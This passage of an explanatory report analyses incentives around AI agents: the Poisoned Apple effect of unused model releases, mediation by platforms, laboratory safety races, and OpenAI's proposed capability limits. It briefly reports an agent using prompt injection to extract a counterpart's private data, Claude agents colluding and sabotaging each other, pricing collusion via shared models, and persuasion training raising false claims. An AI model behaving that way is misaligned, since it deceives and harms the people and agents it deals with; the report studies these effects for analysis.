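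Once the fifth model exists, both Alice and Bob earn more under the new rules than under the old ones, so the regulator's response isn't a mistake. A promise never to change the rules would not have protected Bob, because Alice would then have used the fifth model and left him with 0.40.

### Why the rules have to change

If the rules stay the same and the game with four models has only one equilibrium, adding a fifth model that nobody uses cannot change the outcome. Suppose a pair of choices is an equilibrium with five models available, and neither party uses the fifth. Removing the fifth model gives neither party a new option to switch to, so the same pair is also an equilibrium with four models. Since the game with four models has only one equilibrium, the outcome is the same in both games.

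In the Poisoned Apple effect, a model that nobody uses changes the outcome because the regulator responds to its release by changing the rules. Alice's and Bob's final choices were already an equilibrium under the new rules before the release, but the regulator had no reason to adopt those rules while the old ones gave it a perfect score. The release of Gemini 1.5 Pro made the old rules less fair, so the regulator switched to its next-best option.

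The fifth model must therefore be attractive under the old rules and unattractive under the new ones. If the rule change did not affect which models people preferred, a model that Alice wanted under the old rules would still be in use afterward.

### How often releases have this effect

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared the outcomes before and after more than 50,000 simulated model releases. They count a release as a Poisoned Apple if the regulator changes the rules, one side gains while the other loses, and neither side uses the new model in the final equilibrium. Up to about three in ten of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost were Poisoned Apples. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best for the regulator's goal.

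The number of comparisons makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. GLEE covers only 13 models, but there are 53,235 ways to start with some of them and add one more, so the comparisons reuse the same payoff estimates many times. Many also assume a release order that never occurred. In the example, Gemini 1.5 Pro arrives last, but Google released it before the other four models. The percentages describe these hypothetical releases, so they do not measure what share of real releases would have the effect.

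The regulator may also be reacting to very small differences. In an earlier version of the example, the eight possible sets of rules all scored between 0.962 and 1.000 before the release, and the second-best was 0.010 behind the best. Errors in the estimated payoffs could easily change the ranking. A regulator that found two sets of rules almost equally fair might also keep the existing set to avoid the trouble of changing it.

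In the bargaining and price negotiation games, a failure to agree counts as perfectly fair because both sides get nothing, so a regulator that cares only about the fairness score could choose rules under which more deals fail. In the persuasion games, fairness is instead the share of low-quality products that the buyer refuses to purchase.

### Why a power to ban one model can make the effect more common

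Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to influence which agents people choose, and a ban is the most direct way to do so. In the example above, the regulator restores perfect fairness by banning only Gemini 1.5 Pro and keeping the old rules.

Across all the simulated releases, however, the power to ban one model can make Poisoned Apples more common. In bargaining with a fairness goal, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart explain that this power gives the regulator more options, so its best choice before a release can be very different from its best choice afterwards. With four models and eight sets of rules, a regulator has eight options if it cannot ban anything and 40 if it can ban up to one model.

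An invented version of the bicycle sale shows how this can happen. A marketplace wants the buyer and seller to divide the €100 gain evenly, and it can either allow or forbid messages between their agents:

- If it allows messages, the owners split the gain evenly unless a manipulative agent, X, is available. The seller then uses X to get €65.
- If it forbids messages, nobody uses X, and the seller gets €55.

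Now a developer releases a second manipulative agent, Y, which works as well as X when messages are allowed and is equally useless when they are not. The table shows what the marketplace does if it can ban no agents, at most one, or at most two.

| Bans allowed | Before Y is released | After Y is released | Change in the seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forbids messages, seller gets €55 | Forbids messages, seller gets €55 | None |
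| 1 | Bans X, seller gets €50 | Forbids messages, seller gets €55 | +€5 |
| 2 | Bans X, seller gets €50 | Bans X and Y, seller gets €50 | None |

With one ban, the marketplace can achieve the even split until Y becomes available. It then cannot ban both X and Y, so it forbids messages, and the seller gains €5 because Y is available, even though nobody uses it. With no bans, the marketplace could not achieve the even split even before Y was available. With two bans, it can ban both X and Y and keep the even split.

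The simulated rates follow the same pattern. They rise while the regulator can ban only a few models, then fall once it can ban the new model along with the others it wants to exclude. At the extreme, it can ban all models but one, which leaves Alice and Bob no choice.

Even when the rate is higher, the power to ban cannot lower the score the regulator is trying to maximise for any given set of available models, because the regulator can always choose not to use it. In the invented sale, a single ban gives the buyer an extra €5 before Y's release. The release removes that gain, and the buyer then gets €45 whether the marketplace has one ban or none.

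Other kinds of partial regulation can work well. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulates markets in which firms run by language models choose how much to produce. When the regulator made only the largest firm, with 35% of the market, play its best response to the others, prices fell towards the Nash equilibrium level. When it also regulated the second-largest, with 25%, prices came close to that level. However, the study ran each kind of market only three times. The regulator controlled how firms behaved rather than which models they could use, and no new model became available that could have changed the result.

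### When extra options harm the people who have them

An extra option can hurt the party that receives it, unless the two parties' interests are completely opposed and the rules are fixed. When the two bicycle owners could choose only fair agents, each earned €50. When they could also choose a tough agent, both did, so each earned only €30.

*The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) explains a well-known traffic example that Dietrich Braess published in 1968. Six cars can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it, and a long stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. (The original example has no units, but we can use minutes.) Three cars take each route, so every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

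The city then builds a shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid the long ones. The shortcut takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every car on it. While the new route is empty, it appears to take 70 minutes, so drivers switch to it. In the new equilibrium, two cars take each of the three routes. The narrow stretches now carry four cars each, and every trip takes 92 minutes. A driver who stopped using the shortcut would take 93 minutes.

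In this example, a third of the drivers use the shortcut, whereas nobody uses a Poisoned Apple. Every driver also loses, so none has a selfish reason to want the shortcut built, but Alice gains from the release of the fifth model. If traffic is heavy enough, nobody takes the shortcut, so it has no effect on travel times, as we would expect of an unused option when nobody changes the rules.

Closing the shortcut restores the 83-minute trip. Nagurney and Nagurney mention Stuttgart, where traffic improved after the authorities closed a newly built street, and Seoul, where it improved when a main tunnel closed for maintenance. Many such accounts come from the popular press, and other things may have changed at the same time. Tolls can solve the problem without closing a road.

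If a game has several equilibria, an unused option can affect the outcome without a change of rules. Suppose two firms must choose between standards A and B. If both choose A, firm 1 earns 5 and firm 2 earns 1. If both choose B, the payoffs reverse. If they choose differently, both earn nothing. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) lets firm 1 publicly destroy 2 units of its own payoff before the firms choose.

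Firm 1 would have no reason to destroy 2 units of its money and then choose B, because it would end up with at most −1. If firm 2 sees firm 1 destroy the money, it should therefore expect firm 1 to choose A, and choose A itself. Firm 1 would then earn 5 − 2 = 3. Since firm 1 can secure 3 by destroying money, firm 2 should conclude that if firm 1 keeps its money, it is hoping for more than 3, which it can only get from A. Both firms therefore choose A, and firm 1 earns 5 without destroying anything.

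This reasoning fails if firm 2 doesn't follow every step, or if it can respond by destroying some of its own payoff. *Strategy additions and equilibrium selection* proves more generally that, for any equilibrium without randomisation, adding at most one suitable option for each player can make that equilibrium the only outcome left once the players rule out dominated choices. But whoever adds the options must be able to set the payoffs of the added options freely, and a developer has much less control over how a new model will perform against every other model.

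### Could a developer do this on purpose?

There is no evidence that any developer has released a model to make a regulator change the rules. A release can have this effect unintentionally, and a developer would need an unusual motive to plan it.

A developer earns nothing directly from a model that nobody uses. To profit from a Poisoned Apple, it would have to trade in the market itself, get paid by the side that gains, or expect people to switch to another of its models. In the example, Bob switches from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash after another Google model becomes available. The analysis does not include developers' revenue, so the example only illustrates a possible motive.

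Training a new model for this purpose would be expensive. In a marketplace that lets traders use only approved models, a trader might spend much less by asking the marketplace to approve an existing model. The trader would still have to predict how the marketplace would respond and which models everyone would choose under the new rules.

The regulator in the analysis knows the payoffs for every pair of models under every set of rules. A large marketplace that runs experiments on its own platform could come closer to that knowledge than a government agency. A less informed or slower regulator might never make the change that completes the Poisoned Apple, but that would not necessarily help the losing side. If the regulator in the example had not reacted, Bob would have earned 0.40 instead of 0.46.

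A release that changes the rules without attracting any users should be rarer in a market with many traders than in one with only Alice and Bob. Traders have different goods, budgets and attitudes to risk, so a new model is more likely to suit at least some of them. The effect could still occur in a weaker form if a model with very few users led to new rules for everyone.

The models in GLEE are old. Newer ones might respond less to a change of rules, which would make the effect rarer, or they might differ more in which rules suit them. The percentages depend on the models' age, although the logic of the example holds regardless.

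## How does each AI laboratory's choice affect the others?

AI laboratories, which develop leading AI models, earn money from demand for their agents. Evidence about deployers therefore applies to laboratories only where an agent's results affect how many people choose it or how much they pay. In those cases, one laboratory's design can raise or lower another's sales, because an agent's value depends on which agents other people use.

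### The market for agents

Hadfield and Koh raise three possibilities for such a market but offer no model or data to test them. The numbers here are invented.

Agents may work better with others of their own kind. Suppose an agent is worth €10 a month on its own, plus €1 for every 10% of its owner's trading partners who use the same kind. If 80% of them use A and 20% use B, A is worth €18 and B €12, so B's developer has to make its agent €6 better or cheaper to win a customer. Both developers therefore have a reason to charge less at first to build up a base of users. A's developer also has a reason to keep its agents from working smoothly with B's, because with full compatibility both would be worth €20 and A would lose its lead.

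It is unclear how often real agents have this advantage. Copies of one model coordinate well when they need to make the same choice, but the nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 that all sent their jobs to one server would have done better with more variety.

An agent may instead do well against a rival's agents. In the bicycle sale, a tough agent was worth most to its owner when the other side had a fair one, so a developer of tough agents can charge the most while its rival's fair agents are still common. That developer has a reason to run practice negotiations against the rival's model and train its own to exploit any weaknesses, and the rival has a reason to fix them.

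The third possibility is that one developer supplies both sides. Suppose it takes 10% of its users' gains. Two bicycle owners with fair agents gain €100 together and pay €10, while two with tough agents gain €60 and pay €6. A sole supplier would therefore prefer to sell fair agents, even though each owner would rather have a tough one.

The same incentive harms the public when the firms compete with each other. The two firms in the pricing example earn 32 each when they compete and 36 each at the most profitable joint price. A developer that takes 10% of both firms' earnings gets 7.2 instead of 6.4 if its software keeps prices high. Hadfield and Koh call this "backdoor collusion". The firms do not have to agree on anything, or even know that they share a supplier. However, high prices may not require a shared model. In Lee's simulated markets, mixing two developers' models did not reliably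 weaken collusion.

These incentives would be different if the developer billed by the token. Developers also do not fully control how their agents behave, since many let customers train a model further, and anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.

### What happens when a model learns to win customers?

El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training a model to win over an audience can make it less truthful. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

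El and Zou used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate an audience of 20 characters. For each product, candidate or story, each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that most characters preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

Finally, each trained model competed against its untrained version on new examples, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

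| | Contests won against untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign messages and more encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media.

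The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Some of the increases may be noise. GPT-4o checked each set of sales pitches three times. In two of the three rounds it flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training, so Llama's whole increase comes from the other round. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

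The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But this test does not show that the false claims caused that preference.

Such an advantage shrinks once rivals train their models too. Averaged across the two models, versions trained with text feedback won 53.2% of sales contests against untrained versions but only 50.2% against versions trained by the other method. On social media, their win rate fell from 55.0% to 51.6%. The false claims do not cancel out this way, because the audience reads messages from both sides.

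El and Zou trained their models for a single task, as a deployer might. Their result is relevant to laboratories because laboratories also train models on what people prefer and compete for users' approval. But El and Zou did not measure how that training affects truthfulness in the laboratories' main products, where false answers might drive users away.

Laboratories can also restrict how their customers train models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They met no comparable restriction for sales or social media. A campaign that OpenAI turns away could still use an open-weight model, as El and Zou did.

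### Norms for agents that negotiate

Anthropic has been considering how its agents should behave in a negotiation. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that the company had asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a reasonable outcome. Colliander (2026) writes in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article about that report, that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check in with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company has also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, similar to a power of attorney. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

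These details come from unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's thinking. The company declined to comment, so their accounts do not establish that it has adopted any of these ideas.

Some suspicion of other agents is clearly useful. In one of the 180,000 negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, an agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart by prompt injection (planting text that another agent mistakes for an instruction). Agents can also cause harm when they work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged each other. It warns that interactions between agents could outnumber those between people before anyone understands how to make agents interact well.

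Rules for AI agents could be modelled on those for professionals who act on others' behalf. According to Colliander, Project Swap points out that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

Rules that protect an agent's own user, such as regular check-ins or a test of understanding, should help a laboratory sell the agent. An agent is harder to sell if its rules protect the other side, because the person paying for it may get a worse deal.

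### Can a laboratory afford to refuse hard tactics?

The bicycle sale shows how a laboratory could lose users this way. Suppose two laboratories each sell one kind of agent and take 10% of what their users gain. If their agents are equally good, each laboratory serves one of the two owners.

When both laboratories sell fair agents, each owner gains €50 and each laboratory earns €5. If only one laboratory sells tough agents, both owners buy from it, because tough is the dominant choice for an owner. Each owner then gains €30, so the laboratory selling tough agents earns €6 and the other earns nothing. When both laboratories sell tough agents, each earns €3.

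| | Laboratory 2 sells fair agents | Laboratory 2 sells tough agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 sells fair agents | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Laboratory 1 sells tough agents | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

The laboratories are now in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

The result depends on owners noticing which agent does better and switching to it. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. An owner who cannot see the advantage of hard tactics has no reason to leave a laboratory that forbids them, although published rankings could reveal it.

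The advantage of ruthless bargaining may also be small. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus brought six times as much. A laboratory with a clearly better model could therefore forbid ruthless bargaining and still get its users better deals than a rival would. The dilemma is harder for laboratories with about equally good models, because a small advantage could decide which one a customer picks.

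However, employees swapping books is a low-stakes test. When more money is involved, a tactic such as inventing a competing offer might be worth much more than a ruthless style.

### Safety in a race between laboratories

Laboratories also choose how carefully to test and control a model during development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of teams that can skimp on safety to be the first to build a powerful AI. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues study a similar race, in which companies tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

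A company that develops safely moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost in each round. An unsafe company skips the cost and moves at a higher speed $s$, but it has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, and companies that finish together share it.

Suppose the finish is $W$ rounds away at the safe speed, and the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe companies then average $B/2W$ per round each. Two unsafe companies finish sooner, so they average $s$ times as much if they avoid a setback:

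$$(1-p)\,\frac{sB}{2W}$$

Both companies are better off if both develop safely whenever the risk $p$ is greater than $1 - 1/s$, where $s$ is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the risk must be above 33%.

But a safe company that races an unsafe one gets nothing, because it finishes second. With a prize worth 100 per round at the safe speed and a 60% risk of a setback, the average payoffs are:

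| | Company 2 is safe | Company 2 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 is safe | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Company 1 is unsafe | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

Each number is ten times the one in the table for hard tactics, so the companies face the same dilemma.

Han and colleagues find that when the finish is near, companies that copy success end up unsafe unless the risk exceeds $1 - 1/(3s)$, which is 78% in this example. At 78% risk, a company equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does as well with either choice. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, a range they call the dilemma zone, companies end up unsafe although they would all earn more if they were all safe.

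The dilemma is milder in the upper part of this zone. At a 70% risk, a company with a safe rival earns 45 by being unsafe and 50 by being safe, so two companies that were each sure the other would be safe would both stay safe. Below 67%, each would gain by being unsafe even if it knew that the other was safe.

More competitors make the problem worse, because they raise the chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. With enough competitors, companies end up unsafe even when the risks are very high. When the finish is far away, income from products along the way matters more than the prize, and unsafe companies lose some of that income if they are caught. The chance of detection then has more effect than speed, and companies can even be too cautious, avoiding small risks that would have been beneficial on average.

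The model counts only what the competing companies gain and lose. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt every company in the race, but an accident with a powerful AI could harm people outside it. Safe development would then be better for society at risks well below 33%. Nobody knows the real values of $p$ and $s$, so we cannot use the model to determine whether today's laboratories are in the dilemma zone.

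### What language models do in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the part of the companies. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5. The choices also bring immediate payoffs, taken from Han and colleagues' model:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
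|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players split it. Only a winner can suffer a setback, in which case it loses everything. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe.

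A single unsafe move can be very profitable under these rules. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 59, which is 9 from the rounds plus half the prize. A player who plays Unsafe once takes the lead and wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of under 7%. This player earns about 103 on average. A player who plays Unsafe in every round averages only about 49.

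The models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People in an earlier experiment with the same game averaged 56%, but they varied much more from one another than copies of the same model did.

A low rate does not necessarily mean a model cares about safety, since one well-timed unsafe move can be the most profitable way to play. It may not even mean the model understands the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race. In a separate test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the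 results depended on which letter stood for which action.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how laboratories behave, because people decide how fast a laboratory develops its models. It would be more relevant if those people relied on a model's advice. Two laboratories in the same position might then get opposite recommendations because they asked different models.

### OpenAI's proposal for joint limits

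In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Under the plan its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out on 22 November, developers would commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone (Folha de S.Paulo, *Cientista da OpenAI propõe limitar uso de IA no setor*, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

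Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In the race model, a company that acts safely on its own loses ground to its rivals, and an agreement would prevent this by slowing them too.

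Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which has nothing to do with the company that makes Comet. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next at position $k$ in a text of $N$ fragments, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

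Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a cap on capability means a minimum perplexity. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. On average, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began to solve open mathematics problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

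Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and two objections, which The Rupture Brief summarises. The first is that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. A model with a loss of 0.76 at one company could be more or less capable than a model with the same loss at another.

The second is that laboratories would respond to a cap on pretraining by expanding reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The figures in Kaplan's post show how much a model can improve without a change in loss. A limit based on loss alone would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equally capable because both have a loss of about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index scores them at 127 and 142.5.

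The choice of measure also affects which laboratories an agreement restricts most. A laboratory that is strongest in pretraining would reach a perplexity limit sooner than one that gets more from reinforcement learning, so each has a reason to favour a measure on which it has room to improve. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside perplexity, which could reduce both this problem and the incentive to shift effort to later training.

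OpenAI's two essays do not mention outside checks, while Kaplan's post raises the idea of evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Whether such evaluators would be enough to sustain the agreement depends on what each laboratory would gain by breaking it. In the race with a 70% risk, they would only need to assure each company that the other was developing safely. With a 60% risk, a company would earn more by being unsafe even if it knew its rival was safe, so the agreement would also need a penalty.

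## What could lead to better design choices?

The two players in the contract negotiation each ended up with 3.90 because neither could bind the other to a better choice. A mediator, such as a platform or a regulator, can sometimes change that. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe four ways to do it: restrict the available designs, offer payments, recommend a combination of designs, or control what deployers know.

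### Banning the price tool

If the platform in that negotiation bans Player 2's price tool, both players still choose cheap models, and their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Player 1 gains 0.72, but Player 2 loses 0.05, and the tool's seller loses a customer.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge both kinds of loss. They suggest that a mediator could accept only changes that make nobody worse off, and could count tool suppliers as players in the game. In this example, the platform could leave the tool available, charge Player 1 a fee of 0.10 and pay that money to Player 2 for leaving the tool out. Player 1 would get 4.52 and Player 2 would get 3.95, so both would gain.

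A ban suits a platform that controls which tools agents can connect to. It is harder to enforce when people run open-source agents on their own computers. A ban on only some designs can also backfire when a developer releases a similar design that it doesn't cover.

### A bonus that nobody collects

In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two firms each choose a format for their agents' messages. The first firm has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language. The second has a weaker model, pays more to process text, and prefers a structured format. If they choose different formats, their agents misunderstand each other and both firms lose.

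| | Player 2: language | Player 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Either shared format is an equilibrium with a total of 8. In a third equilibrium, both firms choose at random, so their formats clash 51% of the time and the total averages 1.83.

Suppose the mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses language while the other chooses the structured format. That firm would then get 6 instead of −2. Language is now the better choice for Player 1 whether Player 2 chooses language (5 instead of −2) or the structured format (6 instead of 3). The same is true for Player 2, who gets 3 instead of −2 if Player 1 chooses language and 6 instead of 5 if Player 1 chooses the structured format. Both firms therefore choose language, and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

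The technique comes from *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which studies an outsider that can promise payments but cannot forbid any choice or change the rules. The promise works only if the firms trust the outsider to pay. With a bonus of 7 or less, Player 2 would have no reason to prefer language when Player 1 chose the structured format, but if the bonus were above 12, the firms could profit by clashing on purpose and sharing the money.

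The mediator could just as easily promise the bonus for the structured format, which would make that format dominant. It therefore decides, at no cost to itself, which firm gets 5 and which gets 3. A platform that charges by the token would have a financial reason to favour language.

### Following a coin toss

A fairer mediator could toss a coin and recommend language to both firms on heads and the structured format on tails. Each firm then averages 4.

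Nobody has to enforce the recommendation. When the coin favours language, Player 2 would rather both firms used the structured format. But Player 2 knows that Player 1 has received the same recommendation, so Player 2 gets a payoff of 3 by following it and −2 by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by ignoring a recommendation if the others follow theirs.

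The same method would help the two bicycle owners, who each choose between a flexible and a stubborn agent and average €37.50 without coordination. A marketplace could pick one owner at random to use a stubborn agent and tell the other to use a flexible one. Every sale would succeed, and each owner would average €50.

However, a recommendation cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. If the marketplace told both owners to use fair agents when tough ones were available, each would earn more by ignoring the recommendation.

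### Telling deployers less than the platform knows

The fourth kind of mediation, information design, influences deployers through what they learn. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, a platform knows how creative its users want an agent's answers to be, but each deployer has to choose its agent's creativity setting without knowing this. The platform could tell every deployer, but then all the agents would behave alike, and the platform wants some variety.

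Instead, it sends each deployer a different recommendation that contains a random error. The errors cancel out across all deployers, so the average setting still reflects what users want, while individual agents differ.

Each deployer would do better with the exact figure, so the platform achieves its goal partly by leaving them worse off. That goal could be social welfare, but the same mathematics applies if the platform pursues its own interests.

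### Thirteen models on one bargaining platform

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried mediation on a payoff matrix built from the GLEE data. Two deployers, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them in many markets, and Alice's agent makes the first offer. In the only equilibrium without mediation, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice's average payoff is about 0.047 and Bob's is about 0.026, for a total of 0.073.

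In the first test, the platform allows only Google's Gemini models, apart from the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. Alice then chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bob chooses Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their total rises by 11.26%. The platform has to exclude the old model because otherwise there is a second equilibrium in which both deployers choose it, and their total is lower than with no mediation. A platform that limited its users to one family of models without checking for such an equilibrium could make them worse off.

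The restriction also moves both customers from Anthropic to Google. A platform with a commercial tie to Google would have a reason to adopt it even if it didn't help Alice and Bob. Outsiders would need access to the payoff data to tell a helpful restriction from a self-serving one.

In the second test, all 13 models stay available. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a list of five pairs and recommends one model to each deployer. It draws one pair 65% of the time and another 26%. If both deployers follow the recommendation, they may receive vouchers, such as computing credits. The total rises to 0.0952, 29.6% above the total without mediation. The vouchers cost an average of 0.0073, about 10% of the original total, and nearly all of them go to Alice.

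The 29.6% increase leaves out the cost of the vouchers, because 0.0952 counts only what Alice and Bob gain from bargaining. In an appendix, Madmon and Tennenholtz subtract that cost and get 0.0880, which is about 20% above the original total.

Which percentage is more appropriate depends on whose gains and losses we count and how much the deployer values the voucher. A voucher moves value from the platform to a deployer. If we count all three parties and the deployer values the voucher at its cost, the payment cancels out and the gain is 29.6%. If the deployer has no use for the credits, the cost of the credits is a real loss and the gain is closer to 20%. The platform loses money unless it can charge Alice and Bob for some of the benefit.

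Both percentages may be too high. The platform picks the best scheme using estimated payoffs, and the same estimates are then used to measure how well the scheme works. Pairs of models that scored well by luck are therefore more likely to be recommended. New negotiations between the recommended pairs would show how much of the gain is real.

### Would markets correct themselves?

Some economists would object that intervention is unnecessary, because people abandon designs that work badly. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can discourage experiments or provoke unintended responses, and they call for research on how to recognise the situations that need it.

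We can expect markets to correct designs that hurt their owners. In Lee's simulated markets, the four GPT firms lost profits by overcharging, so each would have had a reason to look for another model. But markets may not correct designs that help their owners and hurt others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues found that when simulated users switched to the models that earned more, cooperation fell further unless something else changed the incentives.

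The parties can sometimes fix the problem with a private deal, such as Player 1 paying Player 2 to give up the tool. They would need a court or a platform to enforce the deal, but nobody would have to choose their designs for them.

### A mediator that the agents elect

Tewolde and colleagues also tested a mediator that the agents design themselves. Each agent proposes a plan for the mediator, and the agents vote on the proposals. Every agent then decides whether to let the winning mediator act for it.

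A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. Delegating is then safe, because an agent that delegates alone does as well as if it had defected. If both delegate, they get the benefits of cooperation.

With such mediators, the average payoff was 70% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation, compared with 7% without any mechanism and 80% with enforceable contracts. It reached 100% after simulated users switched to the models that earned more. The older GPT-4o did much worse than the others, partly because it often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better.

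Success is not guaranteed even with capable agents. If everyone expects the others to reject the mediator and defect, nobody gains by being the only one to delegate.

Since the agents know the plan in advance and vote on it, the mediator has little opportunity to serve its own interests. But the vote protects only the agents who take part. Tewolde and colleagues warn that tools for cooperation can also support collusion. Competing sellers, for example, could elect a mediator that keeps their prices high.

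### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other may not need a mediator. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Hadfield and Koh note that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Suppose the bicycle owners who choose between fair and tough agents both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, bargain fairly. Otherwise, bargain tough." The two programs match, so each owner gets €50. An owner who submits anything else will face a tough agent and get at most €30, so neither owner wants to change.

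Even with this rule available, mutual toughness is still an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out for the prisoner's dilemma. If the other owner's program is always tough, submitting the conditional program brings no benefit. The rule is also fragile. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with a byte-for-byte copy of itself. A single extra space in one program would make both agents tough.

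A program called FairBot avoids the need for identical code. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other forever, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that they don't:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a proof of X exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this much.
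3. Löb's theorem says that if we can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", we can also prove X.
4. A proof of X therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

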